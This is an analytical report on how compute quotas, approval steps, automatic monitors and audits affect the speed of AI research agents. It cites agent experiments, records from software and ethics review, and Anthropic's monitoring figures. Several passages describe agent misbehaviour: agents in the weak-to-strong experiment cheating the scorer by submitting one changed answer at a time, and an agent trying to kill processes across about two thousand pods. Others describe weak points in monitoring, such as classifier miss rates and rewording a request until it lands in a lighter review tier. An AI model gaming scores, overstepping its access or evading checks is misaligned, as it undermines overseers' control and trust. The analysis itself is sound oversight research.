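The 30% share is an assumption, because Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend on running agents for research. Monitoring would slow automated research by 1.5% if the share were 10%, and by 8.5% if it were 60%. The real share is rising fast. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, which means it started at no more than 1%. Monitoring will therefore take up more of the budget as agents do more of the work, even if the overhead per agent stays at 20%.

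At an exponent of 0.78, a quota that halves research compute slows progress by 42%, roughly ten times as much as monitoring does in the example. This applies only if the quota reduces the total compute that goes into research. If one team's quota frees machines for another team, the company's total stays the same, and the loss depends on whether the second team has worse uses for them.

A quota set in GPU-hours also becomes tighter over time unless the company raises it. The stock of AI chips grows about 3.3 times a year, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If a company's own cluster grows at that rate, a quota equal to all of its compute today will equal only half of its compute in seven months. In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of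 the time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. A quota set as a share of the cluster doesn't tighten as the cluster grows.

### How strong is the compute bottleneck?

Most research on these models is about whether AI systems could improve their own algorithms faster and faster without new hardware. If compute and labour are strong complements, a shortage of compute would soon stop the acceleration. In this work, economists consider what happens when a company adds labour to a fixed amount of compute. The CES formula covers that case and also a compute control, which reduces compute while labour stays fixed.

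In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that the compute bottleneck is weaker than it looks. Economists have estimated σ at about 0.7 for American manufacturing. With equal weights, that would limit AI research to about six times its present speed, even with unlimited superintelligent researchers. Davidson finds any limit below ten times implausible, because such researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and improve every part of the software. He also notes that the manufacturing estimates come from periods when the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, whereas automation might change it by a factor of thousands or millions. More efficient algorithms would also let a company run more experiments on the same chips. He thinks σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1.

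Another argument against a strong bottleneck compares three imaginary corporations, each with ten million chip-years of compute. The slow corporation has 800 researchers of median ability and one week to use all its compute. The normal one has 4,000 researchers and a year. The automated one has 200,000 researchers as good as the world's best and fifty years, which represent faster thinking. Most people expect the slow corporation to achieve much less than the normal one. If labour makes that much difference below today's level, it would be a strange coincidence if more labour stopped making a difference just above that level.

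The comparison is less clear than it seems because the slow corporation has 625,000 chips per researcher and too little time for an ordinary training run. Part of its failure would come from using methods designed for a very different balance of labour and compute. Davidson similarly notes that economists find more substitution between inputs over long periods than short ones, as producers reorganise around the inputs they have. For the same reason, a sudden compute quota probably slows research more than one a company has had time to plan for.

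Even if Davidson is right that compute is a weak bottleneck, and additional agents remain useful when it is scarce, limits on compute still slow research considerably. In his preferred range for σ, halving compute slows progress by 29% to 30% with today's labour and by 29% to 40% with a hundred times as much labour.

### Experiments near frontier scale

The strongest reply to Davidson is that large experiments are the scarce input, not compute in general. Researchers often test an idea in a small model first and then in larger ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other ideas show their value only in large models. For example, training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to reason step by step would probably have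 been a waste of time.

Epoch AI also discusses an experiment comparing the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a small training run and 26 times as efficient with thirty times as much compute. Researchers who ran only the smaller experiment would have picked the right design but greatly underestimated its advantage. The largest runs in the study were about a hundred thousand times smaller than the frontier runs to which it extrapolated, so the result is suggestive at best.

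Whitfill and Wu express the number of near-frontier experiments as

E = x × (research compute / training compute)

where x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from small runs. If an experiment of one thousandth the size is just as informative, x is 1,000. Better algorithms do not raise the ratio, because they make experiments and frontier runs more efficient by the same factor. This removes one of Davidson's reasons for optimism.

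Davidson answers that researchers may learn to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments. He also notes that training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute over the past ten years, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the objection, but companies also hired many more researchers over the same period, which may have made up for the drop in experiments. And if Epoch AI is right, part of the measured progress came from using a few existing innovations in larger and larger runs, not from finding new ones through small experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concludes that researchers need more data to settle whether experiments must grow along with frontier runs.

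### A quota on the total or a cap on each job

The dispute has different consequences for a quota on total compute use than for a cap on the size of single jobs. Suppose a company's frontier run takes 100 units of compute, its research budget is another 100 units, and a near-frontier experiment takes one unit. The company can run 100 near-frontier experiments, or a larger number of small ones. A quota that halves the research budget leaves enough for 50 near-frontier experiments. A cap of 0.1 units per job leaves the whole budget available but rules out every near-frontier experiment.

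If small experiments are nearly as informative as large ones, the quota slows research much more than the cap does. With the exponents above, the quota reduces speed by roughly a quarter to two fifths, while agents can adapt to the cap by running ten small experiments for each large one they give up. If progress depends on near-frontier experiments, the cap slows research more than the quota does. The quota reduces speed by up to half, but the cap can stop the company from finding out whether any new idea works at full scale.

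A company under a quota also has some choice about what to give up. If it halves its frontier run along with its research budget, E stays the same and it can test ideas as thoroughly as before, though its final model will be smaller. Under a cap, shrinking the frontier run helps only if the run becomes small enough that experiments within the cap count as near-frontier. In the example, that would mean a run of 10 units instead of 100.

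Since nobody knows which view is right, a hard cap on job size is riskier than a rule that a person must approve large jobs. Near-frontier experiments are few and long, so waiting for approval would delay them little. A full day's review would lengthen a ten-day run by only a tenth.

Ho and Whitfill propose two experiments that would help decide between the views. One is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they improve their algorithms. The other is to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones, though only a few companies have enough compute to do this at frontier scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest making the first experiment cheaper by using AI agents in place of human researchers. That version would also be more relevant to a company deciding how tightly to limit its agents.

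## Controlled experiments that vary what agents may spend

Several research groups have run small experiments roughly like those Ho and Whitfill propose. The groups gave agents an allowance of tokens, money, time or machines, sometimes at several levels, and recorded what the agents achieved. With a tight allowance, agents did much worse when they could check their own results, but only slightly worse when the hard part was judging what was worth doing. None of the experiments made an agent wait for a person to approve a job, so they are evidence about quotas and budgets but not about approval delay.

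### Token budgets on seven benchmarks

Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces that average a little less than a word. A token budget limits how much an agent can read, think and write, but not how much GPU time its experiments use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied the effects of increasing this budget in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). AISI ran up to twelve models on seven benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems.

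In the main part of the study, six models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempted five benchmarks. Each model tried every task ten times and could keep submitting new answers. In half the attempts, it received each answer's score. The table compares the budget evaluators usually allow with the largest budget in the study.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
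|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (tasks at a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems, and the gains on the first two benchmarks differed widely between models. The two software benchmarks gained little because evaluators already allow millions of tokens for them. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from one million tokens to ten million improved results on software tasks by about 25%. A company that capped its coding agents at one million tokens per task would therefore get considerably worse results,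 while a cap of sixteen million would make almost no difference. HealthBench scores did level off, since all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens.

On AISI's cybersecurity exercises, agents' success kept rising with their token budget. For about 8% of the tasks, agents succeeded only with ten million tokens or more. No model could complete a simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

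A token cap affects long tasks first. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% chance of completing cybersecurity tasks that take a person about two hours. With 50 million, they had the same chance on tasks that take 14 hours. Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a company that keeps the same cap loses more performance with each new model.

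AISI suspects that extra compute helps most where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes, as in coding and mathematics. The study's results on Humanity's Last Exam support this. Repeated submissions added 25 points when models were told whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they were not. But the larger budget raised HealthBench scores by only half a point even when models saw their scores, so feedback presumably helps only if the agent can work out how to do better.

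### One machine or many

A quota on simultaneous jobs limits machines instead of tokens. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Meta, tested the effect by running the same system with one, four or eight GPUs on 30 data-science competitions from the website Kaggle. The system was built on Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each GPU had its own agent, and a coordinating program kept the best solutions and handed them out for further improvement. The table gives the system's average percentile rank against the competitions' human entrants.

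| GPUs | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Cutting eight GPUs to four cost almost nothing after a day, but cutting four to one cost 14 points. The standard errors are between three and four points, so the small differences between four and eight GPUs mean little. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also fitted a formula to the results:

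P = 100 × g/(g + 1), where g = 0.97 × log(2.6t + 1) × log(4.9N + 1)

P is the percentile rank, t is the time in hours, and N is the number of GPUs. Logarithms are base ten. The formula implies that, after 24 hours, cutting from eight GPUs to four lowers the percentile rank by about four points, and cutting from two to one lowers it by about seven.

The extra machines improved the results as well as saving time. When both versions had used 144 GPU-hours in total, the one with eight GPUs was 7.5 points ahead of the one with a single GPU. The researchers attribute this to several agents trying different changes to the same program at once, which makes the search less likely to get stuck. When eight agents worked without sharing results, they improved quickly at first but levelled off at the same score as the single GPU. A security rule that stopped agents from seeing one another's work could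 therefore remove most of the benefit of a larger quota.

SkyPilot estimates that the agent in the autoresearch trial reached its best result nine times as fast with sixteen GPUs as in a simulated one-GPU run, which managed about ten experiments an hour. With sixteen GPUs, the agent could also test combinations, such as three values of one setting with four of another, in a single round. Partway through, it noticed that three of its GPUs were faster than the rest and, without being told to, began screening ideas on the slower ones and confirming the best two or three on the faster ones. This was a single run by a company that promotes running such jobs on many machines. The GPUs cost about $260 and the agent's tokens about $9, so for this kind of work a limit on GPU time matters far more than a limit on tokens.

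Weaker agents may gain nothing from parallel machines. In *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), an agent based on GPT-5, a model from August 2025, did worse when it launched several training jobs at once than when it ran them in turn, so a quota of one job at a time would have helped it. In one case it saw empty logs, assumed that three jobs had failed and cancelled them all after 52 minutes.

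### Research problems with an automatic score

Anthropic's best-known experiment of this kind was on weak-to-strong supervision, in which researchers train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A method's score is the percentage it closes of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the performance the strong model would reach if trained on the correct answers.

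In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on the problem. Each copy had its own isolated workspace, but the copies shared findings and code and could submit results for scoring any number of times. They closed 97% of the gap in five days and 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and closed 23%.

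The comparison does not isolate the effect of the budget, because the two people worked with existing methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents' scores were still rising late in the run, which suggests a smaller allowance would have produced a worse result. When all nine agents started without assigned directions, they soon converged on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the two people.

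The agents' high-scoring methods were not always useful in practice. Their best method closed 94% of the gap on mathematics problems and 47% on coding, but Anthropic found no significant improvement when it tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) acknowledges that the company chose a problem unusually well suited to automation. A cap on such work would clearly reduce the score, but it might harm Anthropic's actual models much less.

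In July 2026 METR proposed comparing AI agents with people by "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent achieves the same improvement as people would for the same money. The agent is better value than people only below that budget. METR measured this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. It estimated that human progress costs about $2,500 for each 1% cut in training time, based on interviews with two leading contributors and a language model's estimates of the work involved.

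METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each over five days, including GPU costs, and started them from a record set in March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that survived retesting. Claude Opus 4.8 cut training time by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%, which gave them horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. These figures depend heavily on the estimate of what a 1% cut costs people. If it is $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it is $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400.

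A company setting budgets can learn more from the shape of the curve than from the horizon. Each doubling of spending brought the newer models roughly the same gain, at least into the thousands of dollars. Cutting a budget from $4,000 to $2,000 would therefore lose about as much progress as cutting it from $400 to $200, but save ten times as much money. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks the agents ran many of them inefficiently. A somewhat tighter GPU quota might have removed much of that waste.

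### Open-ended questions

Answers to most research questions can't be scored automatically. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduces "shadow evaluations" to test agents on such questions. An agent receives the central question of an unpublished paper, and that paper's authors review what the agent writes. The study used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's input data no longer resemble the data it was built for.

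Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 of credit for its own tokens and a separate allowance of GPU time. It handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty GPU environments by itself. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agent used just over a third of its credit on the first question and about 40% on the second, although it could check the balance at any time and its instructions encouraged it to spend the rest. On the personas question it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. It tested promising ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them when they failed. Its own AI reviewers never accepted a draft, but it responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims instead of starting again. The researchers extended the deadline by 24 hours,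 and the papers still fell short. They conclude that more time or money would have produced longer papers with the same faults.

That conclusion rests on the agents' logs, because Kirgis and colleagues did not compare larger and smaller budgets. A repeat of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol also complicates it. That model spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had little left when it began to scale up a solution. The budget did limit this agent, although it might have done better by planning its spending. The sample is very small, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Stronger models have appeared since, so poor judgement may no longer limit agents as much as it did in mid-2026.

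Garikaparthi and colleagues varied the budget. They took five published AI papers, removed each paper's new method and asked the GPT-5 agent to find a method better than the existing ones. The agent had $10 and 12 hours per attempt, and its progress usually stopped after about nine hours. Giving the best attempt on each task another $10 and 12 hours did not improve the results. These tasks were scored automatically, so being able to check results is not enough to make a larger budget worthwhile. The agent often failed to carry out its ideas, and it fell short of existing methods even when the researchers told it the main idea of the removed method.

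How much a budget cap slows a company therefore depends on its mix of work, and there is little evidence on this. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) expect agents to bring quick gains in efficiency, which is easy to measure, but doubt that these gains will lead to explosive progress. If they are right, a company should set its loosest compute caps on tuning and efficiency work, where agents most reliably turn compute into results.

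### Limits on how agents work

Wen and colleagues also tried restricting how the agents worked, including a cap on how often they could submit results for scoring. With unlimited submissions, agents learned to cheat, for example by changing one answer at a time and watching the score to discover which answers were correct. The cap stopped the cheating only when it was extremely tight, at about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and cheated in the same ways. A cap tight enough to stop them would also have removed most of the feedback they relied on for honest work.

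Fixed procedures also slowed the agents. They did worse when they had to follow a set sequence of proposing ideas, planning, coding, testing and training than when they organised the work themselves. Without a set sequence, they often ran a small test of an assumption before running a full experiment. They also did much worse when they started from a large pool of specific, pre-written ideas than when they had only vague directions. These findings come from development runs, not full-scale comparisons, but they give companies that approve experiments in batches another reason to set limits on the work instead of listing every experiment.

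## Records from human institutions that approve, ration or audit work

Software companies, universities and hospitals have long made staff wait for approval, and their records cover far more work than the experiments on agents do. But most of the data show only correlations between practices. The records may also be a poor guide to how agents behave, because people seldom probe a rule thousands of times and can lose their jobs for breaking one.

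### Approving changes to software

Many companies require a change advisory board from outside the team to approve changes to live software before release. Others rely on code review by a teammate and automated tests to catch errors. A research programme now called DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), part of Google Cloud since 2018, has compared the two approaches by surveying software professionals.

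Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* (2014), which draws on more than 9,200 responses from 110 countries, first reported that organisations needing outside approval released changes more slowly. They recovered from failures no faster, and the share of their changes that failed was hardly lower. Organisations that relied on review by colleagues performed better. In DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* (2019), respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if an outside body or senior manager had to approve significant changes. DORA found no evidence that this approval was associated with fewer failures. It also tested, and found support for, the explanation that when approvals slow releases down, teams save up their changes and release them in larger batches, which fail more often.

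The result on speed is more convincing than the result on failures. In the 2014 survey, the failure rate did not correlate strongly with any specific practice, so the measure may have been too crude to show a benefit from boards. Boards may also be a response to failures. DORA notes that organisations often add approvals after failed releases. If the organisations with boards were less reliable to begin with, their boards could prevent many failures and the organisations would still look no better than the rest.

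*Implementing technology change*, a report by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, uses records of more than a million changes at financial firms in 2019. Review boards approved over 90% of the major changes they considered, and some rejected none all year. Major changes caused an incident 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for all changes. Major changes are more complex, so the comparison does not prove that review boards are useless, but the boards did let many faulty changes through. Emergency changes, which go through some checks faster, caused new incidents 1.5% of the time. That figure may be too low, because staff had often already opened an incident for the problem they were fixing. The FCA also found that firms whose governance arrangements were more than a year old had fewer incidents from changes, which counts in favour of formal control.

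DORA's explanation about batches probably applies to agents. An agent that has to wait for each approval has a reason to put more experiments into one request, which gives the reviewer more chances to miss something. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends colleague review and automated tests for individual changes, with extra scrutiny for high-risk ones. The 2019 report also suggests automatically blocking any change that would raise computing costs past a threshold, even if a colleague has approved it. A company could apply the same rule to an agent's jobs.

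The failure rates are a poorer guide, because most of the failures that DORA and the FCA count are accidents, which teams notice and can usually reverse. A company cannot take back stolen model weights, and a saboteur would try to make a harmful change look ordinary. A board that prevents few accidents might still be worth its delay if it stopped one theft, but these data cannot show whether it would.

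Review by colleagues may also stop being the fast option once AI writes much of the code. LinearB's *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026) found that AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) wait 4.6 times as long for a reviewer to start, though the review itself takes half as long. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports a 441% increase in median review time, based on data from 22,000 developers. Both companies sell tools for managing software teams, so they have an interest in the problem, but queueing theory would also predict longer waits.

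DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), a survey of nearly 5,000 people, linked AI use to faster delivery and less stable releases. A year earlier, DORA had linked it to slower delivery and less stable releases. According to Kodus' *DORA 2026*, the programme's next report examined when AI-assisted development is worthwhile. DORA's guidance still cites the 2019 survey, which predates coding agents, as its evidence on approval boards.

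### Waiting and rationing on shared clusters

Researchers on shared clusters often wait much longer for a machine than a quick approval would take. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, monitored a university cluster of 319 GPUs for ten days in autumn 2024. The median wait was nearly two hours for a job on one GPU and two days for a job on several. Reviewing requests during those waits would have delayed few jobs. But the cluster's 150 users submitted about 740 jobs a day in total, fewer than SkyPilot's single agent submitted in eight hours.

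Jobs waited in these queues even though the cluster used only 29% of its GPU computing capacity. Each job reserved whole GPUs, and half the jobs used less than 5% of the processing units on theirs. Users also estimated their jobs' run times poorly, which made scheduling harder.

Quotas can add to the wait, but how much depends on their design. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019) studied 96,260 jobs that Microsoft staff ran over 75 days in late 2017. Each group had a quota of GPUs, but the scheduler lent idle ones to groups that wanted more and could take them back when the cluster filled up. Quotas caused only about a fifth of the waiting time. The rest came from large jobs waiting for GPUs close together when the free ones were scattered across many machines.

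*DeepShare* (2026) describes a university cluster where groups had fixed monthly quotas. Groups used up their quotas in bursts and then left GPUs idle, so jobs queued behind the limits while average GPU use was below 20%. The two clusters had different users and hardware, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a quota slows research less if other teams can borrow what its holder isn't using.

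That lesson applies to agents only when the quota exists to share machines fairly. If a company sets the quota to limit how much a rogue agent could do, lending the agent idle GPUs defeats the purpose. The company could still lend those GPUs to other teams for approved work.

The Microsoft data also show how much compute a limit might save without harming research. About 30% of jobs failed or were stopped by their users, and these took up 55% of GPU time. Among successful jobs with usable records, about three quarters came within 0.1% of their best result after 40% of their training. Jeon and colleagues suggest first running each job briefly on a small pool of machines, or even one GPU, to catch simple errors. For agents, this trial run could include a security check.

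Some research clusters also ration by project. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that lends GPUs to outside researchers, approves each project in advance and sets no limit on GPU-hours for researchers with full project access. It asks for a progress update three times a year. Jobs are limited to 48 hours, but researchers can ask for an exception, which staff consider case by case.

ACCESS, a programme that allocates time on publicly funded American research computers, asks for more justification for larger requests. ACCESS's *Use credits* gives the limits in credits, each worth roughly one hour on one processor core. An hour on a GPU uses more credits.

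| Tier | Credit limit | What researchers submit | When ACCESS decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 400,000 | An abstract | Usually within two weeks |
| Discover | 1.5 million | One page | Usually within two weeks |
| Accelerate | 3 million | Three to five pages | Usually within two weeks |
| Maximize | No general upper limit | A full proposal | After a panel review, held twice a year |

In the first three tiers, researchers receive at most half the credits at the start and the rest after a progress report of up to three pages. A company could release an agent's budget in the same way, so that a person looks at the results before the agent spends the rest. The timing would have to change, though, because two weeks is a small part of a year-long project, while an agent may finish its project overnight.

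Both schemes sort requests mainly by size and scientific merit, and neither was designed to stop someone determined to cheat. Sheinberg and colleagues found that 34% of jobs ran until they hit their time limit. Some were meant to, and saved their progress so that another job could continue. Users can get around a 48-hour cap the same way. CAIS also restricts its cluster to safety research and suspends people who use it for anything else. Suspending one copy of an agent achieves much less than suspending a person if hundreds of other copies have the same tendencies. The company would have to restrict all of them, or hold the employee who launched the agent responsible.

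### Ethics review of research on people

Before researchers can study people, an ethics committee usually has to approve the plan. American institutions call these committees institutional review boards and sort studies into three tiers by risk. Exempt studies need no committee review, expedited studies go to one or a few members, and the rest go to a meeting of the full committee.

Many hospitals may take part in one study, so researchers can compare how long different review boards take over the same plan. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* tracked approval of an observational study of patients with brain injuries. The median time to approval was 114 days, with a range of 1 to 535 days. In *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations*, 34 boards each received one of two study plans. They took between 0 and 130 days, and none objected. The risk of a study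 cannot explain differences this large between reviews of the same plan.

Much of the delay seems to be waiting. *Ethical review of COVID-19 research in the Netherlands* reports a median review time of 98 days for regular studies in 2019 and 10.5 days for COVID-19 studies in the same months of 2020. The committees' own part of that time fell from 50 days to 8, and they still turned down two of the 28 COVID-19 studies. Some of the speedup presumably came from putting urgent studies first, which a committee cannot do for every request.

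Paperwork and extra signatures also take time. In *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, 14 hospitals needed about 45 days to prepare their submissions for one study and about 14 days to get them approved. *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* found that total approval time depended mostly on the number of additional reviews, such as those for biosafety. A company that requires separate signatures from its security team, its safety team and the owner of the cluster should likewise expect approval time to depend mostly on the number of signatures. Agents can do the paperwork quickly, so signatures would account for a larger share of their delay.

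Expedited review can save little time, or none. *Characteristics and Causes for Non-Accrued Clinical Research* reports that it took 51 days on average at an American medical centre, compared with 60 for full-panel review. *Ethics review of studies during public health emergencies* reports that the World Health Organization's committee averaged 14 working days for expedited reviews and 18.8 for full ones during the Ebola epidemic. At a Kyrgyz committee, expedited review was slower than full review before the Covid-19 pandemic, with a median of 15.5 working days against 9.5, according to *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)*. These comparisons do not adjust for differences between the studies in each tier. Still, a lighter tier is unlikely to save much time if its requests wait in the same office for the same staff.

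Exempting a whole class of studies should help more, because it removes the wait for a committee. The medical aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) stopped sending studies to its review board if they only analysed routine clinical data that MSF had already collected. *Innovations in research ethics governance in humanitarian settings* reports that the board's workload still grew, from 56 requests in 2010–11 to 72 in 2012–13, so it would have grown further without the exemption. Exemptions only help if committees grant them, and a Thai committee granted none in 45 months, according to *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?*. For agents, the equivalent is for software to identify low-risk jobs and start them at once.

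Ethics committees also approve the plan for a whole study rather than each measurement, so the delay is small relative to the study's length. At the American medical centre, studies that recruited participants stayed open for 43 months on average, so a 60-day review added less than 5%. For an eight-hour agent project, the same proportional delay would be about 22 minutes.

Inconsistent decisions would be a bigger problem with agents. The boards at the 14 hospitals put the same study in different tiers. A researcher normally has to accept the local board's decision, but an agent could reword a request many times until a reviewer or automatic classifier put it in the lightest tier. A company would need to link repeated requests and count them together.

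Each panel of the Thai committee picks one approved study a year, usually a risky one, and inspects it on site. Even such a small sample can influence researchers, because failing an inspection could shame them or end their careers. A company cannot count on agents to fear either outcome, so it would have to audit enough of their jobs to find the bad ones.

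## Automatic screening, risk tiers and audit in use

AI developers in 2026 mostly use other AI models to oversee their AI research agents. A model checks an agent's actions before they take effect or soon afterward, and people review only the few it flags. Developers avoid most of the approval delay and need far fewer reviewers, but they pay for extra compute, and their protection now depends on how often the automatic check misses something.

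### Screening every action at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives figures on how the company oversees its own agents and suggests that other companies publish theirs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. An online monitor checks every action before it takes effect, usually within seconds. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, and the monitor blocked roughly 21,000 of them, or about one in 47,000.

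A second system reviews transcripts of what agents did, after the fact. It flags about 100,000 a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives the flagging rate as one or two transcripts per 1,000, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week, so a person sees about one in every one or two million.

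Human reviewers could not replace the online monitor. Reviewing a billion decisions a month at thirty seconds each would take about 8.3 million hours, or some 52,000 people working full time. It would also slow the agents down. If the 30,000 agents made all of those decisions, each made one about every 80 seconds. Waiting thirty seconds each time, even with a reviewer always free, would reduce an agent to 73% of full speed. A two-second automatic check would leave it at 98%.

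Most decisions, however, are presumably small steps, such as reading a file or running a command, and only some start a job on the cluster. If one in a thousand started a job, the company would have a million launches to approve each month. At five minutes per launch, approving them would take about 520 full-time reviewers. This is a hundredth of the first figure, but still far too many for most companies, so people can approve only a small selection of jobs.

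The low block rate shows that the monitor rarely interrupts research. It is much weaker evidence that the monitor protects against harm, because a monitor that missed everything would also have a low block rate.

Anthropic also reported that, in a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of its compute for AI research and development, and about 12% of the compute for the part that AI carries out itself. These shares cover safety work in general, although Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, and Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* both described them as shares for safety monitoring. They therefore do not show how much compute goes to overseeing agents. They are also conservative because, as Soni explains in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Anthropic classed compute as capability work when it advanced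 safety and capability equally.

### When people approve every step

The best data on step-by-step approval come from commercial coding agents. By default, Claude Code used to ask users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these requests. By August 2026, they approved 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

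Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users were careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Although some of those users must have disliked the approach rather than feared any danger, the difference suggests that people pay more attention to one plan than to a long series of commands. This supports approving a project's plan and limits at the start, as Meta's engineers do.

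Anthropic also tested users' attention directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. Auto mode, the automatic check that Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers rejected six that it had let through. The testers also became less careful during a session, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after fifty or more requests.

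The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so a security engineer guarding a company's newest model would surely do better. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. But the gap is so wide that frequent approval requests seem to protect poorly as well as cause delay.

Many users had already eliminated the permission requests. Almost half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that approved some commands automatically, and many of these rules allowed nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. A company's cluster scheduler could enforce an approval rule that staff could not switch off, but staff could still approve requests without reading them.

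### How the automatic check works

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. Actions that cannot change anything, such as searching files, go ahead without a check. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead unchecked, because the user can review and undo them later. Everything else, including shell commands and web access, goes to a classifier, a second model that compares the proposed action with the user's instructions.

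The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and blocks when in doubt. The second reasons for longer but only examines actions that the first has flagged. Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two together blocked only 0.4%. However, on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, adding the second stage raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. A company could miss fewer dangerous actions by using the first stage alone, but it would block about twenty times as many harmless ones.

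A mistaken block usually delays the agent by one retry, because the agent learns the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the process. An agent running experiments overnight could lose the remaining hours to a few mistakes by the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says the checks may have a small effect on cost and speed.

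Among business customers, users who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more pull requests. Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode in either comparison, so those who adopted auto mode may differ from those who did not. Pull requests also measure the amount of code, which is closer to experiment throughput than to research velocity.

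In one case inside Anthropic, the check clearly saved research time. During a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods, the units in which a cluster runs its programs. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Estimates of how much a control slows research should subtract the time it saves by preventing accidents like this one, although prevented accidents are hard to count.

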